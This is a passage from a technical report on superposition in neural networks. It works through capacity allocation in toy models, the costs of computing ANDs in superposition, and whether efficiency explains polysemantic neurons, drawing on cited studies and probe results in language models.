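For such features, the condition κ > 3 means that p is below 1/3.

The cut-off in p depends on the distribution of the active values. If an active feature takes a uniformly random value between −a and a, Scherlis and colleagues find that κ is 1.8/p, and sharing is worthwhile below p = 0.6. If the active values are Gaussian, κ is 3/p, and any sparsity is enough. Sharing can be worthwhile even for a feature that is active on every input, provided that its values are usually small and occasionally very large, as in a Laplace distribution, which has a kurtosis of 6. Sparsity is therefore only one way to get a high enough kurtosis in this model. Shi and colleagues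 warn against applying the threshold to other models, where the loss may depend on other properties of the features.

### A worked allocation

An example network has two neurons and five features. Each feature has κ = 9, and their importances are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. If the features are signed and have the same magnitude whenever they are active, κ = 9 means that each is active on one input in nine.

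In the quadratic model, the marginal value of capacity is 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ². Equal marginal values therefore mean that nᵢ/Cᵢ is the same number, λ, for every feature that shares. Solving for the capacity gives

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3),

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The multiplier λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the width. Here that value is 2, because the formula then gives

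- 14/6, cut to 1, for the feature of importance 4;
- 2/6, or 1/3, for each feature of importance 1; and
- a negative number, replaced by 0, for the feature of importance 0.1.

The total is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, as required. The marginal values also follow the rule, at 8 for each of the three features that share, 32 for the important feature even with its full dimension, and 0.32 for the minor one.

One neuron computes 4f₁², which is exactly right. The other is polysemantic and computes ⅔(f₂ + f₃ + f₄)². It gives each square only two thirds of its correct weight, which keeps the unwanted products, such as f₂f₃, smaller.

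The loss formula confirms the advantage of this allocation. Each of the three sharing features has nᵢ = 2/3 and contributes 8 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)² × (3 − 1) = 8/3, for a total of 8. The dropped feature adds 8 × 0.1² = 0.08, so the loss is 8.08. If the network instead gave whole dimensions to the feature of importance 4 and one feature of importance 1, the other two features of importance 1 would contribute 8 each, and the loss would be 16.08.

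The same formulas give the best allocation at other widths:

| Width | Capacities when features may share | Loss when features may share | Loss with whole dimensions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 24.08 | 24.08 |
| 2 | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 8.08 | 16.08 |
| 3 | 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 2.75 | 8.08 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Two neurons that features can share perform as well as three without sharing. With one neuron, the important feature takes up all the capacity, and with four, sharing no longer has any benefit.

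The comparison reverses when the features are less sparse, even if their number, their importances and the width stay the same. At a kurtosis of κ = 2, the allocation of 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0 has a loss of at least 2.41, compared with 2.01 for giving two features a whole dimension each.

### How much the answer depends on the model

Scherlis and colleagues took six features in three dimensions and varied the importance of one while keeping the other five at 1. By their formulas, at κ = 9 this feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 0.36 and a whole dimension if it is above 1.82. The range in which it shares widens as κ grows, but a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the rest gets its own dimension however large κ is. When they trained networks on the task, they found a similar pattern, including with a ReLU or a smoother relative of it in place of the squaring. These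 results don't settle whether training generally reaches the optimum.

In Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with six features in three dimensions, however, a feature can remain in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. This agrees with the earlier on/off calculation, in which a feature ten times as important as its partner still shares a dimension if p is below 1/11. So the finding that the most important features get their own neurons applies to the quadratic task and probably doesn't hold for networks in general.

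The autoencoder also has a large region where a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 as its importance and sparsity vary, presumably because the feature belongs to an antipodal pair. In the quadratic model, the capacity changes smoothly.

### What a full layer looks like

Scherlis and colleagues prove that if the capacities add up to m, the feature directions fall into blocks. Directions in different blocks are at right angles, so features interfere only within their own block. Within a block, the directions spread evenly over the block's dimensions (a tight frame), and the squared length of each direction is proportional to its feature's capacity. The pentagon is a block of five features in two dimensions. The worked example has one block for the important feature and another for the three that share.

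The capacities in a block must add up to a whole number, so small blocks restrict how a layer can divide its dimensions, but each block can have its own scale. One large block allows any division but ties the length of every direction to its capacity. In the quadratic model, the loss already favours this link between length and capacity, and all the features that share dimensions end up in one large block. The ReLU autoencoder often forms many small blocks.

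Block size affects interpretability. If the blocks are small, a suitable rotation gives neurons that each mix only a few features, but in a large block every rotation leaves some neurons that mix many.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how close trained autoencoders come to using their full capacity. They trained 3,200 autoencoders, with widths from 16 to 512, on 1,024 equally important features that ranged from always active to active on 1% of inputs. Across these settings, the features' capacities added up to approximately the autoencoder's width.

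They then prove that if the total is exactly m, each feature direction lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ (a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor), and the feature directions in each eigenspace form a tight frame. This is essentially the same block structure, derived another way. In this case, a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the stretching factor.

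The fit is slightly worse for very sparse features, where the total falls a little short of the width and a few directions spread over several eigenspaces. The capacity argument is mainly about these features, so the exact theorem describes an idealised version of its main case. Ivanov and colleagues also note that they have verified full use of capacity only in toy models.

The capacities also do not determine how the feature directions are arranged. Eight directions in three dimensions each have a capacity of 3/8 whether they point to the corners of a cube or of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), but only the antiprism appeared in the trained models.

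Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for sharing dimensions, which they call incidental and structural interference. In incidental interference, unrelated features may share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, related features may share dimensions because the network needs the relationship, as when "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle that reflects which beats which.

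The allocation rule for the quadratic model applies only to incidental sharing. The model's loss splits into one term per feature because the features are independent, and correlations between features would generally make those terms depend on each other. The rule therefore does not cover the circle that the months form, in calendar order, in the text model of Prieto and colleagues.

### Large layers and unequal frequencies

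The quadratic model gives every feature the same distribution, and if κ is above 3, its solution gives equally important features the same capacity. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that this does not hold in large ReLU autoencoders. They trained models with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features and measured the length of each feature direction. In narrow layers, the features split into a represented group, whose directions had similar, sizeable lengths, and a group whose directions had almost no length. As the layer widened, the represented group grew until it included every feature.

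Even the narrow layers represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues explain why adding at least one extra feature is always beneficial. If a layer already gives m features a dimension each, it can add another feature opposite one of them, so the two share a dimension with little loss, as in h = f₁ − f₂.

For later additions, the comparison depends on the width. Dropping a feature costs the same in a layer of any width, whereas representing it causes interference that grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. If k̄ is the average number of active features, the two costs balance at a width of order

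k̄ log(d/k̄).

This formula has the same form as the one for the width at which sparse optimisation can recover k active features, even though Guo and colleagues derived it by asking which features are worth representing. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the formula with its constant gives a width of 265, and the trained models represented every feature by the time the width reached 350. The agreement is reasonable, given that the formula holds only in the limit of very large systems.

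In a large-system approximation, the last feature becomes worth representing at twice the width at which a represented feature and a dropped one have equal losses. The width is doubled because adding a feature also increases the interference on all the features already represented.

When the width m is well below the critical width, dropped features cause most of the loss, which is proportional to k̄ and depends only weakly on m. When m is well above the critical width, interference causes most of the loss, which grows roughly with the square of k̄ and is inversely proportional to m.

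Guo and colleagues then made some features more frequent than others. The layer represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last, so it had to be wider to represent them all. The loss was still lower than with equal frequencies, because the frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference.

To measure these shares, they used the leverage score, a measure related to capacity whose values add up to the layer's width whenever the directions span the layer. Their formula for how the shares respond to frequency assumes that all frequencies are close to the average. In their test, the most frequent feature was active about five times as often as the average one, so they rely on the formula only for the direction of the effect, not its size.

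## Which resource sharing saves: dimensions, parameters, bits or arithmetic

So far, this report has treated width as the only scarce resource. People who call superposition efficient often also mean that it saves weights, memory or computation. A code that saves one of these four resources can waste another.

### Storing a million features

In the earlier example of a million on/off features with ten active at once, Vompa's formula gave a width of about 1,500. Suppose the network stores each of those 1,500 numbers in eight bits. A code with one dimension per feature needs a million numbers, but only one bit for each.

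| | One dimension per feature | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the activation vector | 1,000,000 | 1,500 |
| Bits in the activation vector | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Weights to read out every feature | none | 1.5 billion |
| Numbers that are not zero | 10 | about 1,500 |

The shared code saves width. Its apparent saving in bits comes from sparsity, not from the overlapping directions. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features out of a million, so 178 bits are enough to record which ten are active. A plain list of ten 20-bit addresses takes 200 bits. The shared code uses 60 times as many bits as the list, but a neuron can read a feature from it with a single weighted sum, which isn't possible with a list of addresses.

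Precision sets a hard limit on how many bits a layer can hold. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each of a layer's m numbers lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. Changing the feature directions doesn't change this limit. For example, the code h = f₁ − f₂ has only three possible values when both features are on/off, so it can't distinguish all four combinations of them.

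Reading features out of the shared code takes many parameters. Each feature needs its own 1,500 weights, and in general an explicit linear readout of d features from m dimensions has m × d weights. A network can avoid most of these weights because a neuron in the next layer needs to pick out only the features it uses. Inspecting all the features requires the full readout, which is partly why the sparse autoencoders discussed later are so large.

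Whether sharing saves arithmetic depends on whether the hardware can skip inactive neurons. An ordinary dense layer computes every neuron on every input, so a narrower layer needs less arithmetic. If only active neurons require arithmetic, a neuron shared by ten features, each active on one input in a thousand, requires it on about 1% of inputs. Ten dedicated neurons would each fire on 0.1% of inputs, which adds up to the same amount of arithmetic without any interference. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Elhage and colleagues, who concluded that networks able to skip inactive neurons should have less superposition. They gave no protocol or numbers for their preliminary comparison. If each feature is spread over many neurons, as in the table, the shared code needs more arithmetic than dedicated neurons when inactive neurons are skipped.

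### Computing takes more width than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the resources needed to store features with those needed to compute them. In its main task, the network receives d on/off features, of which at most two are active, and outputs d′ new ones. Each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only when both are on. Each ordered list of input pairs defines a separate task, and one architecture has to handle all of these tasks with only its weights changing.

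If the number of active features stays fixed, a width of order log d′ is enough to store the outputs. Computing them takes a width of at least order √(d′ log d′) if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed.

The proof is a counting argument. There are d′! ways to order d′ different ANDs, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′ log₂ d′. A fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits, so m² must be at least of order d′ log d′.

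For a million ANDs, log₂(d′!) is 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, this takes 2.3 million weights, or one matrix of about 1,520 by 1,520.

Allowing errors doesn't reduce the number of bits much. Adler and Shavit select a large subset of the tasks in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2δ of the test inputs, where δ is below 1/2. As with an error-correcting code, a network that is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the inputs can then match only one task in the subset, so the number of bits stays of order d′ log d′.

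The bound implies that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

They also built a network that comes close to the limit, with a width of order √d′ log d′ and a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, it works as follows.

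1. The network approximately recovers the input features from their shared code.
2. Each AND has a channel, which is a small random set of neurons. The network sends both inputs of the AND to its channel, where they add up.
3. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a full signal in the channel only if both inputs are on. Channels overlap, so other inputs can cause weak signals in some of the neurons.
4. Averaging over each channel shrinks the weak signals, and a threshold removes them. The outputs are then exact, and the network writes them in a new shared code for the next block.

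The network doesn't need to build the wide list of recovered features, because the matrices for neighbouring steps can be multiplied in advance. Inputs that take part in very many ANDs would overload the channels, so the full construction treats them separately. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found the same channels in small networks after ordinary training.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, so a network built for one particular list of ANDs could be much smaller. A deeper network could also hold the same number of bits in narrower layers. If the outputs may come in any order and the network may make errors, the bound falls to order d′ bits.

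Shi and colleagues caution that the bound counts errors only on the d′ pairs on the list, each of which should switch on one output. If the test covered every possible pair of inputs and the list were short, a network that always returned zero would be right nearly all the time. The construction is for two active features, and the width it needs grows exponentially with the number active at once.

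### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of d features, a task that doesn't require specifying a list of pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 10,000 features, this takes about 50 million neurons.

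In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. The neuron responds when at least two features in its subset are on, but its output doesn't identify them. To find the AND of features a and b, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both.

Suppose that each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.02, and that three features are on. The expected average is then

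- 1.02 if a and b are both on, because every neuron in the average outputs 1, except for the 2% that also read the third active feature and output 2;
- 0.04 if a is on and b is off, because a cancels the bias and each of the other two active features adds 1 to 2% of the neurons; and
- about 0.001 if a and b are both off, because a neuron then responds only if it happens to read at least two of the three active features.

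A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the first case from the other two. With 250,000 neurons, or one for every 200 pairs, about 100 neurons read any given pair, which keeps the averages close to these values.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸ d / ε² is enough to read every AND to within ε on every allowed input. The number of pairs grows as d², so the saving is enormous for large enough d. But the formula isn't a practical estimate of how large a real network must be. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The proof ignores constant factors and leaves generous margins, so the true requirement is probably much smaller, as in the example with 10,000 features, but the theorem can't be used to work out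 how much smaller.

That formula assumes that each input feature arrives separately. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer receives only approximate values, and the sufficient width rises to order √d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. In a deep network, each layer's errors also feed into the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. They state that a width of order d^(2/3) k², again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then handle deep circuits on nearly all inputs with at most k features active at each step. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

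The all-pairs task has d′ ≈ d²/2 outputs, so a width of √d is roughly the fourth root of d′. This is well below Adler and Shavit's limit of √(d′ log d′), but the two results are consistent because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which task it is. Sharing neurons does require more weights for the readout. With 10,000 features, reading every AND from the shared neurons takes about 100 nonzero weights per pair, or 5 billion in total. Using a separate neuron for each pair takes only two input weights per neuron, or 100 million in total.

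A layer may provide these ANDs without having learned them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. So a probe that finds the AND of two properties in a trained network may have found something that no later layer uses. They also acknowledge that their model may be far from real networks, which could use features that aren't binary or sparse, and that their view of neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

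### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues earlier trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. A separate circuit for each input would take two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, but the trained network shared its neurons among inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the all-pairs task, argues that the early toy models focus on representation and perform largely trivial computation.

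*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to give a clearer example. Its network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For every input x, the network has to output ReLU(x) + x. A residual connection, which bypasses the neurons, supplies the x, so the 50 neurons appear to have 100 ReLUs to compute.

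A dedicated network can compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, which causes no error, and positive half the time, with an average square of 1/3. Its expected squared error is therefore 1/6, and the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network's error was lower.

Braun and colleagues built the model to test a method that splits a network's weights into components. The components mostly matched single inputs. The researchers could remove half of them with little effect on the output, as long as they kept those for the active inputs. When they removed those too, the error rose sharply. Some components also partly served another input, but overall, 50 neurons seemed to perform 100 separate computations.

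Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the original model, was one of the team. In that model, each input travels along a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivers each input mixed with small amounts of the others, and the neurons have to correct for this. The whole task is mathematically equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone on the target

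y = ReLU(x) + Mx.

Here x is the list of 100 inputs, and M is a table of the overlaps between their directions with the signs reversed.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer beat the dedicated baseline on sparse inputs. A random M brought the advantage back. The advantage grew as the typical size of M's entries increased to about 0.03, then shrank at larger sizes. To test whether M merely helps training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss went straight back to the baseline.

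Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M alone. It beat the baseline but not the trained network, so they did not fully explain what the trained network does.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing here

Much of this follows from counting dimensions. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the output, so with 50 neurons, every output lies in the same 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space, no matter what the neurons compute.

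Without M, the targets are independent and equally variable, so no subspace is much better than any other. The best one misses almost half of the total, as the dedicated network does. If p is the probability that an input is active, each target has a mean square of p/6 and an average of p/4. Its variance is therefore p/6 − p²/16, and the lowest possible squared error is

1 − 0.375p times the baseline.

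At p = 0.02, no choice of weights can beat the baseline by more than 0.75%. This small gain is possible because the targets have a positive average. The possible gain is larger when inputs are often active, and Bhagat and colleagues found that networks beat the baseline in that case. Those networks used one neuron for each of half the inputs and added a roughly constant offset to the other outputs.

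M makes the directions unequal. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, the mean square of the target is proportional to 1 + 2λ + 2λ², apart from a small correction for the average. This is below 1 when λ is between −1 and 0, so a network can reduce its loss by dropping these directions and keeping the others. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions with positive eigenvalues. If M is large, the λ² term dominates, which fits the decline they saw at larger scales. The calculation gives only a lower bound on the loss and doesn't show how 50 ReLU neurons approach it.

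The same obstacle appeared with linear readouts. Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder avoids it by applying a ReLU after the readout, but this network applies its ReLUs before the readout, so any interference in the readout passes directly to the output.

### A different loss produces a shared code

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept 50 neurons and 100 inputs but removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). They trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

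A fourth-power loss heavily penalizes ignoring a feature but barely penalizes slight interference spread over many outputs. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared, but when raised to the fourth power they total 1 and 0.01 respectively.

The network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the errors were spread by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio would be 1 if half of the features had no error and the other half had equal errors, and 0 if all the errors were equal. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents from 2.5 to 8. Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the rest gave a fourth-power loss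 28 times as high as the trained solution's.

The limit from the output subspace still holds, so the shared solution's squared error is at best about 1% lower than the dedicated one's. The shared solution avoids large errors on active features but makes many small ones on inactive features. Which solution is more efficient depends on how much a small error matters.

In the shared code, each input strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights inside the codewords average 0.34, while the rest are about −0.02. The readout nearly inverts this pattern. It also shrinks its outputs, which limits the interference from overlapping codewords. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, compared with a target slope of 1.

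Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that the choice of neurons identifies the input by moving the activations that one input produced onto another input's codeword. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that had only three adjustable numbers: one for weights inside the codewords, one for weights outside them and one for the scale of the readout. This raised the loss by only 13%. Codewords designed by hand, with five neurons each and as little overlap as possible, did about as well. The remaining gap comes from differences among individual weights, which they only partly understand.

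This looks much like the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, but here the pattern emerged during training without being built in. The match is loose, though, because the inputs are continuous and the network has a single layer with no error correction.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similar effect of the loss in a larger set of small networks, 400 trained on one family of tasks. They measured the interference that remains with the best linear readout of each network's code and divided it by the smallest interference possible for that number of features and dimensions. This ratio is 1 if the features share the dimensions equally and becomes large if some features get almost no share. Squared error led to ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, and the fourth-power loss led to 1.0002. Random directions also have a ratio of almost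 exactly 1, so the low ratio means that the network gave every feature an equal share, not that training found an unusually good arrangement.

### Parameter efficiency

The 50-neuron network saves neurons but not weights. It has 5,000 input weights and 5,000 output weights. A dedicated network with 100 neurons needs only 200 nonzero weights, because each neuron has one input and one output. Even without the small negative weights, the codewords take up about 550 input weights. A positive input also activates five to seven neurons instead of one, so the shared network would save no arithmetic on hardware that could skip inactive neurons. *Compressed Computation* explicitly makes the same trade in its model of the all-pairs task, limiting the number of neurons but allowing many parameters.

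For a chosen list of ANDs, whether sharing saves parameters depends on how one stores the dedicated network. With 2,000 input features and a million ANDs, a dense layer with one neuron per AND has 2 billion weights, nearly all of them zero. Adler and Shavit's construction needs on the order of d′ log² d′ parameters, far fewer than the dense layer for large tasks.

But one can also store the dedicated network as a list of connections. Each AND then takes two 11-bit addresses, for a total of 22 million bits. Any network that can handle the whole family needs at least 18.5 million bits, whether or not features share neurons, so a shared code can save at most about 16% of the list. Adler and Shavit's construction exceeds this minimum by a logarithmic factor, so for large tasks it doesn't save even that much.

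Sharing is therefore parameter-efficient for these AND tasks only if the alternative is a dense layer that stores every zero. That is often the realistic alternative, because most networks use dense matrices. Shi and colleagues found no general result that superposition makes networks more parameter-efficient. The evidence that trained networks share computation comes from small models, and in the clearest case the sharing appeared only after a change of loss. Language models normally train on the probability they give to the next word, not on the square or fourth power of an error, and none of these experiments tests which kind of solution the next-word loss favours.

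## Whether efficiency explains polysemanticity in trained networks

Sharing dimensions among features can lower a network's loss, and small networks trained on artificial data do share them. Polysemantic neurons in a language model could still have another cause. For the capacity argument to explain them, the model must have more useful features than dimensions (premise 1), it must learn to share dimensions because doing so lowers the loss (premise 3), and this sharing must cause the polysemanticity (premise 4).

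### What it means to allocate capacity

People who study superposition often write that a network allocates its capacity, or that it chooses to store a feature along a shared direction. They may mean that

- the weights with the lowest loss share dimensions;
- training arrives at shared dimensions because this lowers the loss; or
- something weighed the alternatives and chose to share.

Whether the best weights share dimensions depends only on the task, the data and the loss. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best weights share dimensions if the kurtosis is above 3. Guo and colleagues argue that in large ReLU autoencoders with sparse features, the best weights always store more features than there are dimensions. For the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute, sharing helps very little under squared error but a great deal when the loss is the fourth power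 of the error, so the claim that sharing is efficient is incomplete without a specified loss.

Training may not reach the best weights. Shi and colleagues point out that Elhage and colleagues' maps of dropped, shared and dedicated features describe where training ended up. The maps don't compare the best possible shared code with the best possible dedicated one.

In a toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were active and observed the effect on individual neurons. As features became rarer, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic. When each feature was active on 5% to 8% of inputs, five neurons carried eight features, and all five were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Random starting weights can't easily explain a change that follows sparsity this closely, so premises 3 and 4 both look right in this setting.

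No evidence suggests that anything chose the arrangement. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. It never compares a shared representation with a dedicated one or computes any feature's capacity. Engineers choose the width of the layer, and the rest of the "allocation" is the point where the pushes on individual weights balance. The rule of equal marginal values describes the best such point but doesn't imply that anything applied the rule.

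Gradient descent takes only small steps that reduce the loss, so it can get stuck with two features on one neuron while the neuron next to it does nothing. A designer assigning features to neurons would presumably use the spare one.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that neurons can become polysemantic even when their layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report by several of the same researchers, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism.

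The network is a ReLU autoencoder without biases and with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d). Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations and favours using few neurons for each feature. The loss for feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where j runs over the other features and wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. The first term pushes the feature direction towards length one. The second pushes it away from directions that overlap with it positively, and the third pushes every weight towards zero with the same force.

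Early in training, the second term is weak and one can ignore it. A weight then grows if its size is above

λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

and shrinks if its size is below this threshold. The push towards length one is proportional to the weight, but the penalty's push is constant, so large weights grow at the expense of small ones. As the direction approaches length one, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights until only one remains. The gaps between the weights only widen along the way. The winner is therefore the neuron that happened to have the largest weight for that feature before training began.

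Two features can have the same winning neuron. With random starting weights, this happens with probability 1/m for any given pair. If the two winning weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the neuron computes f₁ − f₂, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Since the two features are never active together, the ReLU readout separates them perfectly. The loss is the same as if each feature had its own neuron, so training can't lower it by separating them.

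There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about d²/(4m). The researchers trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this trend, including the factor of 1/4 to a fair approximation. For their range of widths, the formula gives:

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of the layer |
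|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 512 | 32 | 6% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

Widening the layer is a poor way to remove the last mixed neurons. The expected number of them falls to one only when the layer has about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for each feature. If a shortage of dimensions were the only cause, 256 neurons, one for each feature, would have been enough.

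The right-hand column matters more for explaining real networks. The share of mixed neurons falls with the square of the width, so if this toy model is any guide, collisions can make a large part of a layer polysemantic only when the layer has roughly as many features as neurons. Incidental polysemanticity therefore doesn't require premise 1 in its strict form, but it still requires enough features to fill much of the layer.

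By the earlier definition, the colliding features are technically in superposition, but only in the trivial sense, since the overlap saves nothing.

#### How far the mechanism might extend

The result in *Incidental polysemanticity* depends on some convenient assumptions, including that two features never occur together. A reader commented that the result is probably very sensitive to this assumption, and expected polysemanticity to fall a lot, perhaps to zero, if each feature switched on independently. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features do occur together only very rarely, and that it would be worth measuring how the result changes with how often they do.

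A short calculation suggests that collisions could be hard to undo even if the features are sometimes active together. Suppose the network moves a small part ε of one feature's weight to an unused neuron. The overlap between the two features' directions and the reconstruction error change only by an amount of order ε², but the L1 penalty rises by an amount of order ε. For small enough ε, the rise in the penalty is larger than any reduction in the error. Gradient descent therefore leaves the feature where it is, although moving all of it to the unused neuron would lower the loss. However, the calculation doesn't rule out that features that are often active together might never settle on the same neuron in the first place.

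The L1 penalty is the other weak point. Without it, the autoencoder has no privileged basis, and it makes little sense to ask which neuron a feature belongs to. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that modern networks rarely use such a penalty and that their privileged bases mostly come from other sources, such as the ReLU. Lecomte and colleagues later proposed noise in the neurons as a second possible cause, so the effect doesn't depend on the penalty alone. No one knows how strong it is in a large language model.

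*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares networks with different numbers of neurons, each trained to decode 512 features. Starting training with a negative average bias, rather than an average of zero, made the trained networks more monosemantic. The more polysemantic networks performed better when they had fewer than 512 neurons, while the more monosemantic ones performed better when they had more than 512.

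The first half of that result fits the capacity argument well. The second half counts against premise 3, because the networks that started with zero bias kept too many polysemantic neurons to reach the lowest loss possible at their width. So training arrives at the efficient solution when neurons are scarce, but may not when they are plentiful.

### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

The simplest alternative is a rotation, as in the earlier example of two features and two neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists this as the trivial explanation. It also describes a proposal by Marshall and Kirchner in which neurons become polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several of them.

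*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds two more possibilities. A network may represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no single direction carries its value. With the earlier code h = f₁ + 2f₂, someone who looked only for inputs with a high h would see a mixture. Or the network may use a compositional representation that doesn't consist of separate features, in which case there is no good way to count how many features share a neuron.

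Researchers typically judge whether a neuron is mixed or clean by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for themes. But in 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in activation space can look meaningful too. A theme among the top inputs is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the neuron for that theme, and several themes are weak evidence that several features share it. Comparing neurons with random directions would at least show how many themes to expect by chance.

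In principle, the rotation is easy to tell apart from superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, showing that a layer has more recoverable features than dimensions would be enough. Neuron labels don't show how many features there are or how their directions are arranged.

### Neurons in language models

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sparse probes, classifiers that can read only a few neurons. A feature may have its own neuron if a probe can detect it well from that neuron alone, but it is spread out if the probe needs several neurons that each also respond to other things.

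One neuron responded to six unrelated short sequences of words, while another responded to French text and apparently nothing else. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that, overall, the early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while the middle layers had dedicated neurons for higher-level features.

The capacity argument can explain this. Compound words and other fixed phrases are extremely numerous, and each is rare, so they are good candidates for sharing neurons. "This text is in French" is a single property that is active on every word of a French document and helps predict all of them, so one would expect it to get more capacity. But the explanation came after the observation, and other differences between early and middle layers could be responsible.

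The bigger gap is that Gurnee and colleagues didn't identify more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. Superposition would produce a probe that combines several mixed neurons to detect one phrase, but so would a rotation. The probe results are therefore good evidence that phrases are spread over shared neurons, but much weaker evidence about why.

In passages of his 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata says that superposition didn't cause polysemanticity in the early networks that convinced the field. He blames several ordinary and mostly fixable issues instead. According to IBTimes UK, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B found that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

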